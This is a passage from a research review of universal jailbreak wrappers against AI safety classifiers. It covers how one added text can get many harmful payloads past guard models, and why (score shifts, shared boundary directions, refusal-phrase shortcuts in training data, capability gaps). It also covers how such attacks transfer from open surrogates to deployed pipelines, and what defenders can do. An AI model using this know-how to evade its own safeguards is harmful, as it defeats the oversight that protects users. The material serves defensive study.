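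However, the two sets also differ in their mix of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless conversations, which most guard models pass correctly, while 135 of the 145 new prompts are meant to be blocked. Young's totals can be used to roughly separate the effect of this mix from a real decline in detection. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones, so its detection did decline. Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8% overall, but almost entirely because of the mix, since it caught between a fifth and a quarter of the harmful prompts in both sets. Some of the new prompts that Young prints also look innocent out of context, so passing them may be correct.

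Altering requests can make one guard model miss more harmful ones and make another stricter. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which introduces a competing guard model, reports that Qwen3Guard-8B missed 8% of harmful requests when they were clean and 15% when they were altered. Llama Guard 4 missed 38% of the clean ones and only 16% of the altered ones, but the share of harmless requests it flagged rose from 7% to 24% after alteration.

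Results for the same classifier vary widely between tests. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 4% of the harmful answers in Eiras and colleagues' unaltered set, 43% of the harmful clean requests in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, and 78% of the harmful prompts in Young's collection. A miss rate under attack is therefore hard to interpret without the miss rate for the same payloads unaltered. Most of these benchmarks also average results over many attacks, which can hide a single wrapper that works on nearly every input.

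In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on the same 100 cases with and without fixed additions, and counted how many correct detections each addition undid. They also sent unaltered inputs repeatedly to measure how often each system changed its answer, so that they would not mistake random variation for a successful attack.

One added statement made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged. Meta built the model to moderate conversations with chatbots, so email is an unfavourable test. The same statement made Prompt Guard 2, another Meta classifier, flag more of the hidden instructions it is meant to detect. Li and colleagues also instructed GPT-6 Astra to act as a judge. On harmful chat requests, a different added sentence reversed 56% of its blocks, but only 9% of those by JEV, a judge from TypeSafe AI that returns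 probabilities and writes no text. This sentence changed what the message asked for, however, and the team warns that letting it through is not necessarily a mistake.

JEV's results show that universality depends heavily on the domain. None of eight forged inputs got any harmful chat request past it. On phishing, forgeries of the same kind got 19% to 29% of the emails it had flagged past it. Li and colleagues suggest that JEV resists attack when it can check a clear rule but is more vulnerable when it must weigh many cues at once.

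*ToolRosetta* (2026) uses a placebo to study a related question, whether the format of an AI agent's action affects the classifiers that check it. Rewriting actions as shell commands, the text commands that operate a computer, changed TS-Guard's verdicts 15.6 percentage points more often than the placebo did. The verdicts of three other specialised guards changed at least as much, but because they blocked more harmless actions, which raised their false positive rates by 27 to 47 points. Two large general-purpose models hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 5 missed one more of 352 unsafe actions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash changed no verdicts on the same set. StepGuard, a newer specialised model, was also stable, so not all specialised guards have this weakness.

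### From open models to deployed ones

Almost all of this evidence concerns models that researchers can download or instruct as they like. Young left out commercial classifiers because the providers' terms of service restrict adversarial testing. GPT-6 Astra is a current model, but a general-purpose model told to act as a judge differs from the classifier stack that OpenAI runs around its products. Open guard models mostly give one verdict on one text, while Anthropic's recent design combines an exchange classifier with a linear probe. Anthropic also retrains its classifiers after red-teaming.

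The public evidence for systems of that kind is the red-teaming already described, which found universal jailbreaks against two of Anthropic's systems. These show that a single reusable attack can defeat a strong classifier together with the model behind it. Such systems also seem much harder to attack than Llama Guard 3, since the attackers needed long searches or substantial effort, while one fixed statement was enough against Llama Guard 3. But Anthropic's 2025 contest had only eight questions, all about chemical weapons, so its payloads were far more alike than photographs from a thousand categories.

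## Why does one wrapper work on many different payloads?

A universal wrapper stays the same while the payload changes, so it must work because of something common to how the classifier processes many payloads. There are four main explanations. The wrapper may lower every payload's score by a similar amount. The boundary between "harmful" and "harmless" may bend the same way around many inputs. The classifier may have learned a misleading cue from its training data. Or it may be worse at interpreting text than the model it protects. More than one explanation can be true at once, but each calls for a different fix.

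### A score shift that does not depend on the payload

Many classifiers end with a simple calculation. The earlier layers turn a text x into a list of numbers f(x), called features, and the last layer computes a score

s = w·f(x) + b.

Here w is a list of weights, one for each feature, and b is a constant. (Earlier, w stood for a wrapper.) The classifier blocks the text if s is above the threshold. A payload's margin is the distance between its score and the threshold when the attacker sends it without a wrapper.

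If a wrapper changes the features by the same amount for every payload, it also lowers the score s by the same amount, D, each time. The wrapper then gets all payloads with a margin below D past the classifier, and only those. If the classifier converts s to a probability with the usual logistic formula, lowering the probability from 0.97 to 0.49 takes a D of about 3.5.

The share of payloads the wrapper works on then depends on how the margins are spread. If they follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1.5, this share is Φ((D − 4)/1.5), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. A wrapper with D = 2 gets about 9% of payloads through, one with D = 5 about 75%, and one with D = 7 about 98%. A fairly small increase in D can therefore turn a poor wrapper into a nearly universal one.

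A defender can lower the threshold by 2, which raises every margin by 2 and cuts the success of the D = 5 wrapper from 75% to 25%, but also blocks more harmless traffic. It is better to reduce D itself by retraining the classifier to put less weight on the features that the wrapper changes.

In work on images, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that one change can work on many inputs because the direction of the change matters more than the input it starts from. *FlipJev* (2026) found similar evidence for text. In its black-box test of a safety judge, one fixed addition moved the scores of all 30 held-out unsafe cases towards "safe", while neutral text of the same length changed the average score by at most 0.01.

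Karne (2026) ran a more exact test in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewriting 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt wording without changing what they asked for. Karne measured the average difference that blunt wording makes to the internal activations of the guard model Qwen3Guard 8B, then added it to the activations for indirect requests, leaving their text unchanged. Unlike a wrapper, this raises the guard model's scores, but it tests the same assumption, that one fixed shift has a similar effect on every input.

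The last column of the table gives the score-shift model's predictions if the margins were normally distributed. These predictions use the measured starting point and one fitted number, the size of a full step, which is four standard deviations of the margins.

| Size of the shift (1 = full step from indirect to blunt) | Requests flagged, measured | Requests flagged, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% |
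| 0.1 | 42% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The fit is close, but it covers only one guard model and a few points. Shifts of the same size in a random direction left the rate between 26% and 28%.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in the refusals of four small chat models. They computed each model's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A payload's alignment with this direction corresponds to the margin, and the distance that an added text pushes the activations away from it corresponds to D. Across 990,000 pairs of payload and added text per model, attacks succeeded more often on all four models when the push was stronger. On three of the four, they succeeded less often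 when the payload was more closely aligned with the refusal direction. Similarity in meaning between two payloads explained less than 5% of the variation in whether an attack carried over from one to the other, as expected if the push hardly depends on the payload's subject.

The simple picture no longer holds when D varies from payload to payload. If D has a standard deviation of 2 and is unrelated to the margin, the wrapper with an average D of 5 gets 66% of payloads through instead of 75%, while the one with an average of 2 gets 21% instead of 9%. Ball and colleagues' measures explained about 69% of the variation in success on Qwen 2.5 but only 19% on Llama 3.2, so on some models other factors account for much of the variation.

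Networks are far from linear in their inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that image networks behave in a markedly non-linear way even close to the original image, and more so in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The last layer is linear in its features, but a wrapper may not change those features by the same amount for every payload.

### Decision boundaries that bend alike

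A classifier's decision boundary is the surface that separates inputs with different labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that their universal patterns worked because this surface has a similar orientation around different photographs. For each image x, they computed r(x), the smallest change that alters its label. This change is perpendicular to the nearest part of the boundary, so it shows the boundary's orientation there.

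They scaled these arrows to equal length, placed them side by side in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how far the arrows collectively extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The values dropped quickly, whereas they decline slowly for arrows pointing at random, so a few directions accounted for most of the network's arrows.

The team then drew a random vector from the 100 leading directions and added it to new images. It changed nearly 38% of the labels, compared with 10% for ordinary random patterns. Their computed pattern, which used the best direction instead of a random one, changed 85%. They estimated that without this shared structure, a universal pattern would have to be at least ten times as long.

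For a linear classifier with two labels, all the arrows are parallel, and the geometric explanation reduces to the score shift. A follow-up paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi et al., 2017), proved that if the boundary is only locally flat and the arrows lie close to a space of m dimensions, there is a universal direction whose required length grows with √m. The length needed for a random change grows with √d, where d is the number of dimensions of the input. But in real deep networks, m turned out to be too large for this to explain how small the patterns are.

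The curvature of the boundary accounts for the rest. If the boundary curves around an image like the wall of a round room, a step to the side reaches it sooner than if it were flat. The team found directions in which the boundary curved this way around most images. They needed only 100 images to find these directions in a small network, and random vectors drawn from these directions changed nearly 85% of the labels on new images. The original search method did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images.

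*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) concludes instead that decision boundaries are largely linear. The two results may be compatible, since the 2017 paper also found the boundary nearly flat in most directions and sharply curved in only a few.

Curvature also helps explain why retraining on universal patterns achieved so little. The curved directions allow many different patterns, so a network that learns to resist ten of them remains vulnerable to others. The 2017 paper therefore proposes suppressing the shared curved directions during training. Consistent with this idea, the 2019 paper reports that the singular values declined more slowly in a network that had trained on attacks, which suggests that its boundary had less structure in common across inputs. However, the repair may reduce accuracy. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* cites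 an analysis in which any gain in robustness would make a network less accurate, because its accuracy and vulnerability were so intertwined.

All these measurements come from image networks. A text classifier's internal activations also have a geometry, but an attacker can reach only the activations that some text produces, so shared curvature may be harder to exploit in text classifiers.

### Misleading cues in the training data

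Geometry describes the boundary but not why training produced it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the weakness to the data. Let y be the correct label, either +1 or −1, and let f be any feature that a classifier could compute. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y·f(x)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each input:

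E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

Ordinary training teaches a classifier to rely on any feature that helps it predict, even a fragile one. If its predictions for many inputs depend on the same fragile feature, one change that reverses the feature will affect them all.

One experiment tested whether fragile features carry information. Researchers took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, altered each picture slightly so that a standard network put it in another category, and relabelled it with that wrong category. To a person, the pictures looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong names. The researchers then trained a network on them and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, where guessing would score 10%. The network classified 63.3% correctly when the wrong categories had been chosen at random. It still classified 43.7% correctly when each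 category had always been changed to the same other category, so that everything visible in the training pictures pointed to the wrong answer.

Later papers dispute how much this theory explains. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use fragile features from attacks that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. The theory does not cover the second kind, and Ilyas and colleagues had accepted that other causes were possible. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are generally useful, since useful features should also be enough for learning good representations. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features are small parts of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, a defender cannot remove them without losing real information.

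In text, the cues are easier to identify. Wallace and colleagues found that the words that misled their sentence-pair models were strongly associated with one label in the training data. Even without a search, adding the words most typical of the "contradiction" label cut accuracy to below 4% on "entailment" pairs, where one sentence follows from the other. This also suggests why the attacks worked much less well on contradictory pairs. The models seemed to associate the "entailment" label with two sentences sharing many words, and a fixed addition cannot create that overlap for every pair. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) reports that spreading the misleading words evenly over the labels and retraining helped a model unlearn the association.

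Safety classifiers pick up cues in the same way. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined WildGuardMix, a public training set for guard models. Of its 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, 10,651 were refusals, all labeled "harmless". A classifier can therefore learn to treat refusal language as a sign of safety, even when harmful content appears beside it.

The team added phrases of that kind to harmful answers and tested nine guard models. On WildGuard, which was trained on this data, at least one of three phrases reversed the verdict on 37.7% of the harmful answers, more than half of those it had originally caught. Three neutral sentences did so on only 0.7%. For two guard models whose training data contained more varied safe answers, the phrases reversed the verdict on about 5% of the harmful answers, hardly more than the neutral sentences did. This comparison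 links the weakness to the training data, although the models also differed in other ways.

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) says the likely cause is a simplicity bias, which makes training favour an easy cue over a complex judgement of intent. If so, developers need to break the link between cue and label, and Karne's results show that they have to do this carefully. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary traffic, Qwen3Guard caught 24% of the held-out indirect requests that the guarded model would answer. Training it on all three wordings of other harmful requests raised this to 98%, but the classifier then also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, because it had learned to treat indirectness itself as a sign of harm.

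Karne then added harmless requests in all three wordings. Detection stayed high at 89%, and false positives on indirect harmless requests fell to 1.1%. The repaired classifier still flagged 9% of innocent questions containing a violent word, such as a question about killing a computer process, up from 0.4% for the original. Adding harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, a common remedy for false positives, reduced detection to 4% in a version without the rewritten requests, because those harmless prompts shared their indirect style with many attacks. A classifier can learn to use any style that appears under only one label as a new shortcut.

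### A gap in understanding

A wrapper may also work because the guarded model can understand the disguised request while the classifier cannot. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) called the underlying problem mismatched generalization. A language model learns its general abilities from far more varied text than its safety training covers, so it can follow requests in forms where it never learned to refuse.

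Wei and colleagues studied a model's own refusals. The second cause they proposed, a conflict between being helpful and being safe, hardly applies to a separate classifier, because a classifier doesn't have to answer the user. Using only chat access, their attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests they tried against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of the time. They therefore argued for "safety-capability parity", the principle that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects.

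A disguise that makes the payload completely unreadable to the classifier would be universal for a different reason from one that shifts the score. The classifier's score would depend only on the disguise and be much the same for every payload, so either nearly all payloads would pass or nearly none would.

Two recent papers support the idea that safety training generalises poorly. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), safety training on three kinds of unfinished prompt made a model more vulnerable to most of the other kinds. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that techniques a model could resist separately could defeat it when combined. However, both papers concern a model's own refusals, and neither measures how a model's understanding differs from its classifier's.

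If this explanation is right, developers should use more capable classifiers and train them on as many forms of input as the guarded model can understand. Making the guarded model larger would not help by itself, and Wei and colleagues warn that it could widen the gap if safety training does not keep up. However, a classifier as capable as the guarded model is expensive to run on all traffic. Two-stage screening saves money, but a disguised payload that gets past the cheap first classifier never reaches the better one.

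Linear probes may not avoid this problem, even though they have access to the information the guarded model has extracted from a request. In Karne's tests, two probes and another monitor of the same model's activations caught only 21% to 24% of the indirect requests that the model answered. Three of the four text classifiers did better. The guarded model's internal signal for harm also weakened as the wording softened, so a probe that relied on this signal tended to miss softly worded requests too. Karne did not retrain these monitors on the reworded requests, which might have helped.

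These requests were in plain English, and the guarded model understood them well enough to answer. The classifier could read the text but failed to recognise the harm, so a more capable classifier trained on the same one-sided examples might fail the same way.

### What wrappers do inside a model

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) looked inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open chat model, to see how universal attacks take effect. They studied over 1,000 machine-generated suffixes added to harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of 741 requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

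Researchers measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the model's activations at the last positions before its answer. In successful attacks, the added text supplied an unusually large share, and the harmful request's own contribution almost disappeared in the later layers. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the added text to these positions, the attacks consistently failed. Additions that supplied a larger share tended to work on more requests, but the correlation was moderate (0.55), so this share explains only part of the difference between universal and narrow attacks.

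An earlier study of images, *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), similarly concluded that the universal pattern acted as the main signal inside the network and the photograph as noise. If the payload has just as little effect on a safety classifier's output, the same wrapper should work on many different payloads.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried a repair based on this finding. They weakened the strongest 1% of the signals running from the user's text to the last positions before the answer. On three models, the success rate of a set of existing attacks fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, while scores on two general tests dropped by at most 2.2 percentage points. These attacks predated the repair, so the result doesn't show how well the repair would resist an attacker who knew about it.

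Other work suggests that many requests share a vulnerable direction, but that different attacks use different directions. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that additions fitted closely to one request worked on other requests less often than loosely fitted ones, and suggests that the loosely fitted ones used a broad direction common to many requests. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) used a single category of harm, such as privacy violations, to estimate the direction of successful attacks on a model that reads both images and text. A defence built on that direction also worked for four other categories.

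*HARC* (2026) compared three families of attack and found no common route among them. One left the model's internal signal of harm active but suppressed its signal of refusal, another did the reverse, and the third suppressed both. A defence that monitors only one of these signals may therefore stop one family of wrappers and miss another. Most of this work concerns chat models' own refusals, so it is only indirect evidence about separate classifiers.

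### Telling the explanations apart

Three of the explanations can describe different stages of one weakness. A classifier learns a cue from one-sided data, the cue becomes a direction in its activations that many inputs share, and a wrapper moves their scores along that direction. Karne's findings fit this sequence, since wording had a nearly uniform effect on the scores and training on both sides of the label largely removed that effect. A gap in understanding is a separate problem, because better-balanced examples in familiar forms would not help a classifier read an unfamiliar form.

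The simplest way to test whether a wrapper shifts every payload's score by the same amount is to compare the scores with and without it. Suppose three payloads score 2, 4 and 6 above the blocking threshold. A uniform shift of 5 would leave them at −3, −1 and +1, so the most blatant payload would still be blocked. If the classifier could not read the payloads, or if the wrapper crowded them out, all three would end up with about the same score. Ball and colleagues' finding that closely aligned payloads resist better supports a shift in three of their four models.

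Testers could check whether the wrapper crowds out the payload or the classifier fails to understand it. One test is to block the wrapper's influence inside the classifier. Detection should recover if the wrapper was crowding out a payload that the classifier could otherwise recognise. Another test is to prompt the classifier's underlying language model to restate the disguised request in plain words. If the restatement is correct but the classifier still passes the request, poor understanding is unlikely to be the cause.

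Another way to test for a gap in understanding is to replace the classifier with a more capable one trained on the same data. A larger model should close such a gap but may keep a shortcut learned from the data. Feng and colleagues compared small and large guard models from three families, and their results suggest that both causes contribute. On average, the larger versions lost 6 to 7 percentage points fewer harmful answers to refusal phrases, but the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner still lost 16% in the main test.

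Retraining can show whether one wrapper works on many payloads because the classifier relies on a few cues or because its boundary has many shared weak directions. After developers retrain the classifier on balanced data, testers should search for a new wrapper against it. A new wrapper should be much harder to find if a few cues were the cause, but the search should soon succeed again, as it did for images, if the boundary is the cause. Karne's balanced training raised average detection on 24 unseen benchmarks from 44% to 55%, which favours the cue explanation, but none of the benchmark prompts came from a search against the retrained classifier.

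## When does a wrapper made for one model work on another?

An attacker who cannot freely test a company's classifier can develop a wrapper on a substitute, such as an open guard model, and hope it also works on the company's classifier. The attacker then sends few or no queries to the real system during the search, so the company has little chance to notice. Researchers disagree about how often this works, partly because they measure it differently.

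### Measuring transfer

The simplest transfer rate is the share of payloads on which a wrapper developed on one system, the source, succeeds on another, the target. This rate means little without a baseline, because the target may answer some of the payloads anyway. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, therefore subtract the success rate of the bare payloads:

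gain = success rate with the wrapper − success rate without it.

Suppose a target answers 20 of 100 payloads without the wrapper and 50 with it. The wrapper raises the success rate by 30 percentage points. If the 50 include the original 20, the wrapper worked on 30 of the 80 payloads that failed without it, or 37.5%. Ball and colleagues plot transfer the second way, leaving out payloads that succeed without any attack.

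A wrapper's score on a second model can overstate how well it transfers, because that model may answer some harmful requests without it. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tuned an image to make a model that reads both images and text answer harmful requests. They then showed the image to a version of the same model that had trained three times as long. That version's answers scored about 40% on a scale of how harmful and helpful they were, but they scored about 30% without the attack, so the image added only about 10 points. On the model the image was made for, the score was about 87.5%.

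Whether a wrapper transfers also depends on the target. It only has to lower the score of another classifier, but it has to overcome the trained refusals of another guarded model. Transfer to a whole pipeline requires a single message to pass every classifier and still draw a useful answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that success against each safeguard separately does not predict success against all of them together, because the text that defeats one may trigger another. Most published tests of transfer concern guarded models, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

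### A linear example

In the score-shift model, a wrapper lowers every payload's score on a classifier by the same amount. Call this classifier A, and suppose that classifier B reads the same features but gives them different weights. If the wrapper moves the features exactly along A's list of weights, w_A, then B's score falls by

D_B = D_A × cos θ × |w_B| / |w_A|,

where θ is the angle between the two lists of weights and |w| is the length of a list. If the lengths are equal and the cosine is 0.6, a shift of 5 on A becomes a shift of 3 on B. Suppose also that each payload has the same margin on both classifiers, and that the margins are spread as in the earlier example (mean 4, standard deviation 1.5). The wrapper then gets about 75% of payloads past A but only about 25% past B.

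| Cosine between A and B | Shift on B | Payloads that pass B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4% |

The last row is the baseline, since 0.4% of payloads pass B without any wrapper.

A stronger wrapper transfers much better, even if it performs only somewhat better on the source model. Raising the shift from 5 to 7 increases the share that passes A from 75% to 98% and the share that passes B from 25% to 55%.

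The margins on the target matter as much as the angle. If B's average margin is 2 instead of 4, a shift of 3 gets 75% of payloads through. This may help explain an asymmetry that Ball and colleagues found between two small chat models. Attacks developed on Llama 3.2, the more resistant model, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than attacks developed on Qwen did on Llama. The cosine alone cannot produce that difference, because it is the same in both directions.

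Real classifiers are not linear, but a similar rule holds for small changes to their inputs. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights with the gradient, which is the direction of change in the input that increases a classifier's error fastest. To a first approximation, a transferred attack increases the target's error by as much as an equally large attack built directly against the target, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the source's and the target's gradients. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that this cosine almost perfectly predicted transfer between variants of one defence for image classifiers. The rule is a rougher guide for text, which cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

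Two unrelated models would almost never have a cosine as high as 0.6. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, analyzed the case where one model's internal features are a random rotation of the other's. The cosine then averages zero, with a typical size of about √(2/(πH)), where H is the number of features. For 4,096 features, the typical size is about 0.012. A shift of 5 would shrink to about 0.06 and be as likely to raise the target's score as to lower it.

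That result applies only when an attacker changes the internal features directly. Gupta and colleagues also showed that if two networks compute the same function through different internal features, any change to the input affects both equally. A text wrapper changes the input, so it can transfer between models that differ internally, as long as they respond to text in similar ways.

### Why models respond alike

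Training two models on the same data may be enough for a wrapper made for one to work on the other. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same design and data but different random starting weights. Universal patterns tuned on images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the other classifiers as on the ones they were made for. Patterns tuned on internal activations lost most of their effect on the other classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues' theory of fragile features would explain why the image-tuned patterns transferred, since different models that learn from similar data tend to pick up the same fragile features.

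Another proposed cause of transfer is that models represent text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He tested 10,329 attacks on 20 open chat models from three families (*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, 2025). To compare two models, they checked whether both placed the same prompts close together in their activations, using 10,000 harmless prompts. They then measured how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on the other.

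The prediction was never poor for very similar models, but it was also good for some dissimilar ones. Similarity therefore seems helpful for transfer but not necessary. The measure shows whether the same attacks tend to work on both models, but not how many of them work.

Angell and colleagues then tested whether similarity causes transfer. They trained three models to imitate the answers that models from other families gave to harmless questions, a process called distillation. Similarity increased, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and attacks developed on the imitators worked better on the models they imitated. Distillation also makes two models' answers more alike, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of internal representations. Answers to harmless questions were enough for the imitation, so defenders cannot prevent this kind of copying by making a model refuse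 harmful questions.

Attacks transfer best between models that share a parent. Gupta and colleagues compared 13 versions of Llama 3 3B, the original and checkpoints from further training on three datasets. Attacks on internal activations, which mostly failed between independently developed models, often worked as well on the other versions as on the one they were developed on. The average cosine similarity between the activations of any two versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their parent, so an attacker who can access only a public parent can develop attacks that also work on its private descendants.

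Some evidence counts against shared representations. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) found that attacks developed on Llama 2 7B hardly ever worked on Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B or GPT-4, and suggests that models differ in how they represent harmfulness. Belonging to the same family is also a weaker reason to expect transfer than having the same parent model. The two sizes of Llama 2 were trained separately, whereas Gupta and colleagues' 13 versions all started from the same weights.

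### Conflicting results on text

The strongest evidence of transfer comes from attacks on chat models' trained refusals. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that attacks developed on open models succeeded on 86% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo, 36% to GPT-4 and 22% to GPT-4o. These GPT models are now old. In CyberScoop's September 2026 programme *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Matt Fredrikson, head of the testing company Gray Swan AI, discussed jailbreaks from small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". The programme's summary gives no dates or success rates.

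Meade and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion after testing 13 open models. They used the same method and source models as Zou and colleagues, who had reported wide transfer in 2023. The resulting wrappers produced some gain on two models, but the average gain was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Wrappers made for Llama 2 7B did not transfer even to Llama 2 13B.

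Meade and colleagues used the same requests for tuning and testing and counted negative gains as zero, both of which should have made transfer look more common than it was. But many of their wrappers had little effect to transfer, because they were weak even on the model they were developed on. Three developed on Llama 2 13B had an average gain of only 4 percentage points on that model.

The target's safety training also made a large difference. Models trained only to copy good answers were much easier to attack, both directly and by transfer, than models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, which were very resistant. In terms of the linear example, the resistant models may simply have had larger margins.

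Part of the conflict comes from how researchers select wrappers. Meade and colleagues averaged over three wrappers for each source, while the 2024 paper on suppressing refusals also reports the best of 50. If one wrapper in ten transfers, a team that tries three has a 73% chance of finding none (0.9³), while a team that tries 50 is almost certain to find at least one, so both teams could be describing the same models correctly. An attacker who cannot test on the target should expect roughly the average result, because picking the best wrapper requires queries to the target. Meade and colleagues accept that transferable wrappers may exist, and they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo, but they claim that the method does not produce such wrappers reliably.

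### Images and classifiers

Schaeffer and colleagues' attempts to transfer images between models failed more clearly. In their tests of over 40 models, the images always worked on the model they were made for, and they were universal, meaning they worked on many different requests. But they had little or no effect on other models, even when the team tuned one image against eight models at once.

Attack images transferred only between closely related models. When the models differed only in some additional training data, the harmfulness score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. An image tuned against eight models closely related to a target worked nearly as well on the target, unless the target had gone through a different sequence of training stages.

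Gupta and colleagues explain these failures by how such models process images. Each model learns its own connector, which translates the image into activations that the language model can use. Changing an image is therefore more like changing internal activations than changing text. In support of this, they attacked 16 models from the same collection with text alone. Success rates on models not used in tuning ranged from 0% to 100%, and transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model.

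*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues instead that earlier attacks transferred poorly because they fitted the source model too closely, and it reports much better transfer with a method designed to avoid this. If this is right, the earlier failures were partly due to the attacks rather than to a lasting strength of the models. Gupta and colleagues leave some room for this explanation, because they regard similar internal features as one condition that allows transfer and say there may be others. They also tested only models with a separate connector.

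Few studies have directly measured whether an attack made for one safety classifier works on another. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless images so that guard models would flag them. Across four guard models, the changes worked 78% to 84% of the time, even though the researchers did not know what text users would send with the images. But they assumed full access to the guard model they were attacking, so these rates do not show whether the images would work on a different one.

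### Transfer to a whole pipeline

*STACK*, by McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025), tested an attack developed on a substitute pipeline against a target pipeline, without optimising it on the target. The target was an open chat model, Qwen3 14B, with one classifier on its input and another on its output. The attack succeeded on 33% of a set of clearly harmful requests. The same method of attacking the chat model succeeded on none when nothing was added to defeat the classifiers. An attack developed with feedback from the target succeeded on 71%.

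The 33% figure overstates what an attacker with no access at all would achieve because, to save time, the team tested candidates against the target's individual classifiers and kept the best. The team transferred only the parts aimed at the classifiers. For the part aimed at the chat model, it used an existing general technique with up to 40 versions of each request. But the test favoured the defender in other ways, since the classifiers were set to block 15% of harmless requests, far more than would be acceptable in a commercial product.

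McKenzie and colleagues also expect this attack to fail against an output classifier that checks the answer while the model is still writing it, because the part of the attack aimed at the output classifier did not transfer in a form that would work there. Anthropic's classifiers check answers this way. The result therefore shows that an attack can transfer to a pipeline, but it is a poor guide to the success rate against current products.

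### What defenders can do

Keeping a classifier private prevents attackers from developing wrappers on an exact copy of it. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to release their safeguards or close relatives of them, and not to offer them through moderation services that let anyone submit text and see the verdict. They also recommend making all refusals look alike, so that an attacker cannot tell which component blocked a message. Identical refusals make it harder to use the live system to choose among transferred wrappers, but they may also frustrate ordinary users, who benefit from knowing why a request failed.

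A private classifier can still be vulnerable if the model it was fine-tuned from is public. ShieldGemma, for example, is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, which anyone can download. McKenzie and colleagues suggest starting from a model that is not public, or at least fine-tuning on proprietary data. Starting from a non-public model seems to be the stronger measure, because the 13 versions of Llama 3 remained very similar after further training on different datasets. Neither step guarantees safety, since Angell and colleagues also found strong transfer between some dissimilar models.

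Developers can also combine classifiers that make different errors. If wrapped payloads pass one classifier at rate p₁ and another at rate p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the share that passes both as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two classifiers' failures on the same texts. If each classifier misses 10%, together they miss 1% when their failures are independent, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1.

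A second classifier can add nothing even when the correlation is low. In the linear example with a cosine of 0.6, the wrapper gets 75% of payloads past A and 25% past B. Since each payload has the same margin on both, every payload that gets past B also gets past A, so adding A to B stops no more payloads, although the correlation is only 0.33. The correlation can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal, so it is more useful for developers to count how many of one classifier's misses the other catches.

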